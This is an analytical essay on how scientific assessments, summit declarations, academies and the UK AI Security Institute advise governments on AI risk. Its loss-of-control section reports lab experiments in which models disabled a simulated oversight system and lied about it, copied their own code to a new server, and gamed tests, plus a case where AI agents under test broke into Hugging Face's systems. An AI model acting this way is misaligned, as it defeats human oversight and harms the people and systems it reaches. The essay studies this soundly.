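Someone who declares an emergency is usually claiming that serious harm is reasonably likely, that it may come soon, that acting now would reduce it, and that it is bad enough to put ahead of other business. Scientists can investigate the first three claims, even if their answers are uncertain. No experiment can settle the fourth, because it depends on how much a country values safety compared with other uses of its money and attention.

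Scientists can determine whether an emergency exists if someone else has already defined the term. The International Health Regulations define a public health emergency of international concern as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The head of the World Health Organization declares one after hearing from a committee of experts. The experts still have to use judgment, but the governments that agreed to the regulations have decided what to look for and what a declaration triggers. AI has no equivalent definition that the Royal Society could have applied.

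Without a definition, declaring an emergency is mostly a political act. In May 2019, the House of Commons approved a motion declaring an environment and climate emergency. Decades of climate research supported the motion, but it was members of parliament who chose the term "emergency".

The Royal Society could therefore have confirmed the letter's claim that AI models had begun solving research problems much sooner than most mathematicians expected, which was the part its Fellows were best placed to judge. It could also have said how confident it was that the same would happen in computer security or biology, and left ministers to decide whether that amounted to an emergency. Newspapers would have given such a statement less space than a declaration, and the 42 might reasonably have replied that their aim was to get attention.

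## Scientific assessments and summit declarations

It is up to ministers to decide whether AI counts as an emergency. When ministers from many countries make such decisions together, they usually record the result in a summit declaration, a text that governments agree on at an international meeting. A declaration is only politically binding, so a government that ignores it risks embarrassment but not a lawsuit. People easily confuse declarations with scientific assessments, because declarations often describe risks and mention science, and experts often publish assessments just before a summit.

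### Six differences

| | Scientific assessment | Summit declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | To describe what the research supports | To commit governments to a common position |
| Author | Experts who put their names to it | Officials acting on ministers' instructions |
| Reader | Officials who need to understand the subject | Other governments, then companies, voters and the press |
| Who can veto a sentence | The experts | Any government whose signature the host needs |
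| What silence on a point means | Usually that it lay outside the task or nobody had studied it | Often that governments disagreed or the host preferred another subject |
| What counts as failure | The text is wrong, or its authors misjudged how sure they could be | Important states refuse to sign, or sign and do nothing |

A sentence that is useful in a scientific assessment may be useless in a summit declaration, and vice versa. An assessment can inform a minister that "experts disagree about how soon AI agents will work unsupervised for a week", but a government cannot promise this in a declaration. A declaration can include the promise "We will cooperate to keep AI safe", but this is not a scientific finding because no experiment could show it to be true or false.

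Diplomats write largely for one another. The word "voluntary" tells an ordinary reader very little, but it reassures a government that fears new rules.

The veto probably matters most. Unlike a member of an academy committee, a diplomat can object to a sentence because it would hurt a company at home, without having to admit that reason. The veto affects even small words. In a declaration, "may" is often just the strongest word that everyone would accept. Officials should not read it as an estimate, as they would read "likely" in an assessment that follows the climate panel's scale, which assigns that word a range of probabilities.

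Readers can usually find out why a scientific assessment leaves something out. The 2026 International AI Safety Report no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental effects, and it explains in a footnote that its scope is now narrower. The change does not mean that those problems have gone away. Summit declarations seldom explain what they omit, so outsiders have to guess who objected to what.

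A scientific assessment can be good even if every government ignores it, unlike a summit declaration, which fails if nobody acts on it, even if it is entirely true.

### Four summits

Governments have held four large summits on AI since 2023, each with its own declaration.

| Summit | What governments promised | Who signed | Who declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | To identify shared risks, study them together and develop their own policies | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | None of those attending |
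| Seoul, May 2024 | To work towards common thresholds for severe risks | Ministers from 27 countries, and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | To widen access to AI and make it inclusive and sustainable | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | To support voluntary projects on access, skills and trustworthy AI | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | No leading AI power |

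At Bletchley Park, Britain got the United States and China to sign the same declaration on the dangers of the most advanced AI. Digital Watch's *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, which reprints the text, calls it a world first. The declaration did not require its signatories to adopt any particular rule. Its most lasting result was the International AI Safety Report, which governments at the summit agreed to support.

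Britain also published a chair's statement, which can be bolder than a declaration because the chair writes it alone and needs no signatures. In it, the UK government said that participants had identified "a narrow window for clear, decisive, and committed action", language more urgent than anything in the signed declaration.

In Seoul, ministers promised to work out, before the next summit, when a model's abilities would pose a severe risk without measures to reduce it. China took part in the summit but did not sign, and does not appear to have explained why in public. The Paris text set no such thresholds. Sixteen companies made separate promises in Seoul, including one to publish plans for managing severe risks. Those promises are easier to check, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such plans in 2025.

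France shifted the focus of the summit series from safety to access, jobs, energy use and investment. A British government spokesperson said the Paris text did not give enough practical clarity on global governance or deal adequately with national security. The United States gave no detailed official reason, but Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his summit speech. The two countries therefore seem to have refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons, Britain because the text did too little and the United States because it pointed towards too much control.

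Both signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, which committed them to less because it relied on voluntary projects. The United States signed even though Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, told the summit that it totally rejected global governance of AI. A host can usually get more signatures by asking for less, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of what a declaration achieves.

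Scientists do attend these meetings. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) summarises a session in New Delhi where Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, discussed the report with Singapore's digital minister and the director of the UK AI Security Institute. They talked about AI agents that can use passwords and the internet for long periods with little oversight. But the panel was separate from the drafting of the declaration, and officials did not have to use anything Bengio said.

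The next attempt at a stronger text is British. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed while Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would rest on four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
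- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept from people who would misuse it.

The second and third would be the easiest to turn into duties, because an outsider could check whether a company had reported an incident or let experts in. Burnham hopes leaders will approve the agreement in Manchester in November 2027.

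### Mixed forms

Several well-known texts fall between an assessment that experts control and a declaration that governments control.

#### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives governments more power over its words than any other major scientific body does. Scientists spend years writing each long report, and experts and governments comment on the drafts. The scientists then write a short summary for policymakers. Delegates from the 195 member governments meet for about a week and go through this summary line by line until nobody objects. The scientists at the meeting can refuse wording that contradicts the long report. Governments accept the long report as a whole without editing its sentences.

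Scientists and governments therefore each have a veto. By the time delegates met in Madrid in 1995, the scientists had concluded that people were probably affecting the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted, and delegates argued at length over one adjective before settling on a "discernible human influence". The word was weaker than some of the scientists wanted, but the finding stayed in, and governments that disliked it approved it.

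At a meeting in Berlin in 2014, governments removed figures from a summary that showed how emissions had grown in countries grouped by income. Nobody had shown that the figures were wrong, but some governments feared that rivals would use them in negotiations over who should cut emissions. The figures stayed in the full report, where far fewer people would see them. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped write the report, suggested calling the result a summary *by* policymakers rather than for them.

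#### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have less control over the International AI Safety Report. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the members of its Expert Advisory Panel, but these advisers gave "technical feedback only". A writing team of over 30 people, led by Bengio, had full discretion over the content and could reject any comment. The report makes no policy recommendations.

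The British government still has a large role in the report. The UK AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat, the Crown holds the copyright, and a British minister wrote one of the forewords. There is no sign that this affected the findings, but readers in other countries could reasonably want to know about it.

The writing group includes people who disagree with one another, such as Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who took different sides on how much evidence a government needs before it acts. It also includes Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Kapoor's colleague Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser, as is Thomas Dietterich, who served on the American academies' machine-learning committee.

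The contributors did not have to agree as an academy committee does. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any particular writer or adviser, or any government. Bengio takes responsibility for the whole report. Not requiring agreement makes it easier to finish a report every year, but a minister can't tell from the list of names how many contributors would defend a given sentence.

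The report lists the Royal Society and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences as "civil society" reviewers, alongside think tanks and charities. Its industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Reviewers comment on a draft, and the writers use the comments "where appropriate", so it would be wrong to cite the report as the position of the Royal Society or OpenAI.

The governments that nominated advisers include China but not the United States, which had a nominee on the panel for the first full edition in January 2025. Work could continue without an American nominee because no government had to approve the text.

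#### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments and others discuss what to do.

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Governments chose the members but cannot edit their findings, which "are not subject to UN review or approval", according to the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel's mandate covers only non-military AI, so its omission of autonomous weapons is not evidence of how dangerous they are.

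Agreement among members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is looser than an academy committee's. In its first report (2026), the panel described a "broad consensus" and did not expect any member to endorse every point. The report's disclaimer also calls the agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous".

The panel released that report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) previewed two days of talks among governments, technology companies, academics and civil society. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page describes the report as "a common scientific starting point" for the talks. The panel will publish its next annual report for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

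This division resembles the European arrangement, in which academies review the evidence and other advisers make recommendations, and it is just as hard to maintain. The panel may not prescribe policy, but UN News' *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* (2026) described its report as offering "options" for harnessing AI as well as evidence.

Critics have also called the panel's definitions political. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compared the panel's definition of AI with earlier ones from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and from EU law. Salvaggio argued that each revision moved the people who design AI further into the background, so that a text meant to be neutral made it harder to hold anyone responsible. The criticism is fair for the definition, which describes machine systems that "perceive,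 learn and act", but less so for the whole report, which blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions in a passage Salvaggio also quotes. Still, the definition shows that experts can write politically loaded text without any government asking them to.

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report involve some of the same people. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. If the two bodies reach the same conclusion, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups.

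#### Academies' joint statements

The national academies of the G7 countries have issued joint statements to G7 leaders since 2005, and those of the G20 countries have done the same for G20 leaders since 2017. The academy of the country that holds the presidency normally proposes the subjects and circulates a draft, the other academies ask for changes, and the academies' presidents sign. The G7 academies chose AI and society as one of their subjects in 2019. The G20 academies took up AI in 2024, under Brazil's presidency.

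No government can veto these statements, but an academy can refuse to sign, so drafting them is somewhat like diplomacy. They are a few pages long and give recommendations with little of the supporting evidence. They are useful mainly for showing a head of government that scientists in several countries want the same thing.

The first of these statements, on climate change, caused a quarrel in 2005 when the Royal Society publicised it with criticism of American policy. Bruce Alberts, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, complained that the publicity misrepresented the text and had undone much of the careful work behind it. Academies that agree on the wording of a joint statement can still lose control of its message when one of them publicises it.

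#### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III invited leaders of the AI industry to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises private discussions of international affairs, then held confidential talks with participants and published ten principles on 4 December. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities and charities.

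The principles are broad. According to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), they describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and caution at the frontier as common sense. They also include sharing AI's benefits and burdens fairly.

This is closest to a voluntary code, written with help from companies whose conduct it is supposed to guide. It is not a scientific assessment, because the drafters were stating values and did not set out to review research. It is not a summit declaration either, because no government committed itself to anything, and Ditchley said the aim was not to prescribe a regulatory system.

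The principles could still be useful, because critics can quote them if one of those companies later releases a system that its engineers cannot reliably stop. Because the talks were confidential, outsiders do not know whether anyone proposed a stricter version or who opposed it.

### The claim that people could lose control of AI

The differences are easiest to see if one follows a single claim through several texts.

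| Text | Wording | Stated confidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| American academies' machine-learning report (2025) | None | None | The whole question |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Such risks "may arise" | A definition, evidence and any duty to act |
| International AI Safety Report (February 2026) | AI operates "outside of anyone's control", and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible" | Current systems cannot do this; experts disagree widely about future ones | A probability, recommendations and anything published after November 2025 |
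| UN panel's brief (September 2026) | People "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system | No reliable estimate exists | A forecast |

The academy text is the least helpful because the machine-learning committee left the wider debate about AI safety out of its study. The omission does not mean the members thought the danger was small. The American academies do not appear to have published a study of the question since.

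John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, came a little closer when he welcomed the Dumfries House Principles. He said that engineers had to test and monitor AI systems and make sure "we are equipped to intervene when things go wrong". This is sensible engineering advice, but it is one person's comment in a press release, and he did not say how likely people are to lose the ability to intervene.

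#### What the Safety Report adds

Bengio and colleagues define the claim and break it into three parts that can be studied separately. AI systems would need the abilities to undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gives them the opportunity.

They cite laboratory experiments as evidence of models' abilities. When researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about this. In another test, a model copied what it had been told was its own code to a new server. But models lost track of what they were doing and failed on long tasks, although the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

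There is less evidence about models' tendencies than about their abilities. Models sometimes find loopholes in their tests or behave in ways nobody intended, and the assessment leaves open whether such behaviour foreshadows anything worse. It concludes that there is too little evidence to determine whether today's abilities and tendencies would grow into a risk of losing control.

The report does not give a numerical estimate of the danger. It states that some experts consider even human extinction plausible and others think such outcomes implausible, which is accurate but does not tell a minister how many experts hold each view. It also concentrates on systems that actively undermine control, and mostly leaves aside the possibility that people will gradually hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back.

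#### What changed in the summer of 2026

The Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. On 21 September the UN panel published a brief on the incident. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The Safety Report includes almost the same three conditions.

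The Safety Report and the UN panel define loss of control differently. Under the Safety Report's definition, people have lost control only if regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. People stopped the Hugging Face incident, so it would not count. The UN panel's definition does not require the loss to last, so a shorter failure could count. An official who missed this difference might think the experts had become much more alarmed, when part of the change is in the wording.

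The panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen later. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable. In its press release, the panel was less restrained, announcing that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the panel had attributed a company's failure to the machine. They argued that the agents behaved as anyone should expect of a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. They would hold the company liable, a position that doesn't depend on any view about extinction. They also pointed out that the panel described agents as "willingly" taking risks after disclaiming any suggestion that they had humanlike minds.

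A government can punish careless testing without settling a contested forecast. The panel itself named neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson and discussed liability. But a company's carelessness and a model's behaviour can both be causes of an incident, and blaming the company does not show whether better security would work against more capable agents.

#### What the declarations did with the claim

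The Bletchley Declaration said that advanced models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul, ministers were more specific and mentioned models that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration mentions losing control of AI.

Between January 2025 and February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, experiments increasingly showed models recognising tests, planning further ahead and undermining oversight. The declarations alone would have suggested that the danger was fading. Their emphasis more likely shifted because France and India wanted to discuss other things and the American government had changed.

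By late 2026 the claim had returned as a demand. Burnham said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reported that the Dumfries House text calls for the same thing because the "stakes are ultimate", and that it mentions "potential existential risks". Such demands suit a declaration because a person who thinks the chance of losing control is one in a million can agree with them as easily as a person who thinks it is one in three. For the same reason, their popularity is not evidence about the size of the risk.

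### Should governments help to write the science?

Many scientists think that experts should finish their assessment before governments start to negotiate, and that no official should change the wording. The 2014 Berlin meeting is good evidence for this view, since governments removed accurate information there because it was inconvenient. Even if governments remove nothing, scientists who know that a hostile delegation will read every line may soften the draft in advance, and outsiders will never see what they took out.

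Others reply that governments take notice only of reports they helped to shape. A delegation that has argued over a summary for a week knows what is in it, and its government will find it awkward to dismiss the findings later as foreign propaganda. Officials also know which questions they will have to answer. They may not read a report that nobody in their ministry asked for, even if it is excellent.

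Line-by-line approval does not guarantee that governments will stand by a text, though the climate panel's defenders often credit it for the panel's great influence. In October 2018 the panel's member governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5 °C of global warming. Two months later, at the climate negotiations in Poland, four of those members (the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait) blocked wording that would have "welcomed" the report.

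Keeping governments out does not guarantee influence either. Bengio's team published the first full Safety Report less than two weeks before the Paris summit, and the Paris declaration largely omitted the risks it described. Governments will probably also set aside the findings of the UN panel's first report, as they fairly often do with scientific findings, although Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called them "impossible to set aside" in a United Nations press release when the report appeared.

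The pace of AI development strengthens the case for keeping government officials out of decisions about the wording of scientific assessments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes five to seven years to complete each round of reports. The UN's AI panel published its brief in the same season as the incident it examined, which it could hardly have done if 193 governments had needed to approve each line.

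Requiring unanimous approval is also a problem because so few countries build the technology. According to the UN panel, American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. The American or Chinese government could delete a finding about its own companies. The United States has already opposed the UN panel's appointment, so there is little reason to think it would use a veto sparingly.

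Governments can still suggest questions, nominate experts and comment on drafts, as they do for the Safety Report, provided that the writers publish the comments and their own replies. This would give officials some of the familiarity that the climate delegates gain, without letting them remove anything.

Governments could also respond to an assessment in a separate text. A summit host could attach a list of the main findings to the declaration and ask each government to mark which it accepts, which it disputes and which it has not considered. Most governments would find this uncomfortable, but at the Paris summit it would have shown whether they doubted that people could lose control of AI or simply preferred to discuss something else.

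## What governments do with the advice

Governments rarely announce which findings of a report they accept. To learn whether the advice made a difference, outsiders have to compare what officials thought and did before and after receiving it.

### Three uses of advice

Advice influences a government if officials would have acted or thought differently without it. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), the American sociologist Carol Weiss distinguished several ways officials use research, and later scholars mostly reduced these to three. Advice can settle a decision officials have not yet made. It can change how they see a problem, for example by making them worry about something they had ignored. Officials can also cite it to support a decision they have already made.

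| Use | What would show it | What people can mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice settles a decision | Officials were undecided, then adopted a specific proposal that few others were making | Officials do what many advisers had urged |
| Advice changes how officials see a problem | Officials start using the report's distinctions or asking its questions, even if they dislike its conclusions | Officials and the report's authors draw on the same older source |
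| Officials cite advice for a decision already made | A draft or announcement is older than the advice, or officials quote only the convenient parts | Officials decide quickly because of the advice |

Funding for machine translation fell after the ALPAC report, apparently because the agencies followed its advice. But they had doubts about the research before they asked for advice, so they may have used the report to justify cuts they already favored.

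The second use is the hardest to prove. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights described AI systems as machines that, broadly speaking, "perceive, learn and act". The UN's scientific panel on AI defines them with the same three verbs. The committee may have borrowed the panel's definition, or both may have taken it from another source. Even if the committee did borrow the definition, it might have recommended the same laws using a different one.

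When officials cite advice only to justify a decision they have already made, the advice has not influenced that decision, but it can still help the policy survive a vote or a court case.

### The biosecurity report after the 2023 order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, nearly two months before the National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a study commissioned under that order. On 23 January he ordered officials to review everything done under the revoked order and drop whatever conflicted with the new aim of American dominance in AI. The White House officials who had wanted the study had left. In June the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute, which the study's committee had asked to watch for signs of danger, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

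The new administration still had a chance to use the report because it was writing a plan for AI. The public consultation closed on 15 March, the day after the academies announced their findings. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published four months later, in July, has a section on biosecurity. Most of that section has other plausible origins, so the timing alone does not show that the report influenced it.

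The plan's firmest measure would require institutions with federal research money to order DNA from companies that check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. The idea was older than the academies' report. The 2023 order had required officials to write a framework for this screening, which they issued in April 2024. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace that framework, in an order mainly about risky experiments on pathogens.

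The plan also directed the renamed institute to evaluate frontier models for biological and other national security risks. The institute had begun this work before the academies reported. In 2024, it and its British counterpart tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for biological abilities.

The academies and the White House both wanted better biological data for researchers. The White House's plan called for minimum quality standards and suggested sequencing the genomes of living things on federal land. A biotechnology commission set up by Congress made a similar case for biological data in April 2025, so the White House was getting this advice from more than one source.

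The White House plan does not contain an "if-then" list of warning signs, the academy committee's most distinctive proposal. This is the best test of the academies' influence, because they could reasonably have claimed some credit if the White House had adopted such a list.

In 2026 the government turned its attention to computer security. *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, called the reported focus on cyber abilities "warranted and timely" but proposed adding biological, chemical, nuclear and similar risks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, Executive Order 14409 created a classified framework for assessing what AI models can do in cyber operations. If the academies' report had shaped the government's priorities, biology would probably have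 had a more secure place in its reviews of new models.

Some of the government's decisions left no time for a study. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In August several senators were still asking what public process and standards the administration used to limit access to models, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office. If senators did not know the standards, outsiders can hardly tell whether an academy's ideas influenced them.

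The Department of Defense helped pay for the biosecurity report and may have used it in unpublished work, so it is impossible to rule out influence. On the public record, however, the report at most added support for policies that officials already had other reasons to adopt.

### What British MPs cited

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. For example, no law lets the government examine a model before release, halt its deployment or require its developer to report an incident.

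The MPs agreed their report on 10 November, only four weeks after their first hearing on 13 October, although they also drew on evidence from an earlier inquiry. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), they first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. They immediately put this testimony to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned the AI Security Institute and senior officials.

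In the report's summary and opening pages, the MPs cite these and other witnesses, government and OECD estimates of AI's economic benefits, and a speech by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, but no academy. They also cite an April hearing, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), whose witnesses were the computer scientists Neil Lawrence and Wendy Hall. Hall is a Fellow of the Royal Society, and Lawrence served on the working group for its 2017 report on machine learning. The Society may therefore have had some influence through people it had elected or consulted, but neither was there to give its position.

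The first of the ten gaps is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. The American academies' machine-learning committee had similarly argued in 2025 that society has to decide how much risk to tolerate. Nothing suggests that the MPs got the idea from the committee, and safety engineers have said the same for decades.

The House of Commons Library, which gives MPs impartial research, published the briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) two days before the committee announced its inquiry. The briefing's online summary links to government documents, OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, newspapers and academic journals. It also links to a paper from the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, but not to any academy.

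The simplest explanation is that academies had published little on what MPs wanted to know that autumn. Parliament was asking about AI agents escaping from tests and people losing control of AI, and neither the Royal Society nor its American counterpart appears to have published a study of those subjects. If the Society had answered the mathematicians' September letter with a short reviewed paper by early October, the library's researchers would have received it just in time, and MPs would have had it a month before they needed it.

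Parliament uses academics mostly as individuals. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from senior academics, campaigners, companies and regulators over ten sessions, and appointed Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, as its special adviser. A single adviser can answer an MP's question the same afternoon, but the committee chooses that adviser, and nobody appoints a second expert who disagrees.

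### Institutes that test the models

The UK AI Security Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It is part of a government department and tests leading models before they are released to the public. In the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the aim was to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact".

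The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compiled the institute's test results up to 2025. In late 2023 the models it tested completed fewer than 5 per cent of software tasks that take a person an hour, and by 2025 the best completed more than 40 per cent. In computer security, models went from completing apprentice-level tasks to completing some that normally require ten years' experience. The institute could measure these trends because it ran its own tests over two years, whereas a panel that meets once has to infer them from other people's incompatible tests.

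The institute can do this only while the companies cooperate. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI gave it and its American counterpart access to models, documents, unreleased tools and details of their safeguards, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, 2026) proposed a set of access levels so that evaluators could state exactly what a company had let them see. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell whether testers found no danger because there was none or because they saw too little.

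No law obliges a company to give the institute access to its models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how, in September 2026, the White House reportedly asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute got its access back after 17 days, but a gap that long can mean missing the chance to examine a model before release, which is where the institute's value lies.

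### The letter of 29 November 2026

On Sunday 29 November, Henry de Zoete, director of the AI Security Institute, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter about the growing risks of AI. Burnham asked them to publish it, and the next day he read its main conclusion to a committee of MPs. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that the AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development.

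In the central passage, quoted by Self (2026) in *Burnham*, the directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only once it was already under way. They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

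The best-measured part of their case concerns computer security. The institute had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Doubling every eight months makes tasks about 2.8 times as long in a year, while doubling every five months makes them more than five times as long.

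These figures support a claim about hacking. The conclusion that AI is outrunning human control needs further evidence about how well oversight works and how quickly it improves. The directors were careful to call that conclusion a belief and stress their uncertainty, even though they were writing to a politician in a hurry.

#### How Burnham used it

When Burnham read the letter's conclusion to MPs, he also proposed the Manchester Compact and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday. The Prime Minister's Office attributed his assessment to conversations "over recent days" with the institute and the heads of AI companies, in a statement that mentions no academy.

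The letter is dated one day before the policy it supports. Officials are unlikely to have drafted an international compact overnight, so Burnham probably used the letter mainly to support plans he already had. The institute's earlier briefings may well have helped to produce those plans, and the letter may have made him more worried. Historians would need the drafts and minutes to establish either, and outsiders cannot see them.

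#### What an academy could have added

An academy could not have produced the cyber figures, because it runs no such tests, and it could hardly have given the prime minister an agreed text by Sunday evening. It would also have struggled to learn how much the companies were using AI to build new models, because the companies hold most of that evidence.

A panel could have helped with the conclusion by asking what probability "highly uncertain" stood for, and whether the evidence for current safety techniques is thin because they failed when researchers tested them or because few people have tested them. It could have included economists and engineers with no history in AI safety, and printed a dissent if one of them found the argument about acceleration weak. Outside reviewers would have checked whether the trend in hacking justified the wider claim. A panel could still do all of this, starting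 from the letter, and finish well before the G20 summit.

### Too slow, or not free enough?

Critics can argue that academies are now too slow to matter. The American biosecurity study took more than 16 months from the order to the report, and by then its client had gone. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, had a letter ready for a prime minister's appearance before MPs. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, told The Star that she lost sleep over how fast the technology moves compared with institutions such as governments.

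The US government has also turned to its own officials for advice. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. An intelligence chief can obtain information that no academy will see, and can deliver a warning within hours. But much of what such a task force tells the president will probably stay secret, so outside scientists will be unable to correct its mistakes.

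Academies work too slowly to help in a crisis over one weekend, but they have time to advise on legislation. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and Rough notes that the government had still not introduced them by October 2026. If ministers had asked an academy in their first month in office how to write those rules, even a study as slow as the American one would have been finished almost a year before the library's briefing appeared.

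Defenders of academies reply that an institute belongs to the government it advises and cannot judge it freely. Good evidence supports the first claim. When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Discrimination by AI systems was still a problem, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights later made it one of its main concerns. By mid-2026, according to the institute, Leung was also the prime minister's AI adviser, so the same person helped to run the tests and to advise on how to respond to them.

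The institute also answers some people faster than others. In a letter that the UK Parliament published in September 2026, a committee complained that the institute had left the committee's July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months. The staff may have been overworked, but the delay shows that MPs, who are supposed to hold the government to account, cannot count on the government's own scientists to help them.

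The November letter is weak evidence against the charge, because its plain and alarming warning suited a prime minister who wanted an international agreement on AI. A harder test would be a public finding that embarrassed ministers, such as that voluntary access to models is inadequate. MPs made that argument in *Guardrails for growth*, whereas civil servants who agree would normally tell their minister in private.

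Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute could be an honest international broker, because it belongs to neither AI superpower. They also want it to help build a British industry that checks AI systems for paying customers. These two roles would conflict, because an institute responsible for an industry's growth has a reason not to announce that the industry's checks are poor.

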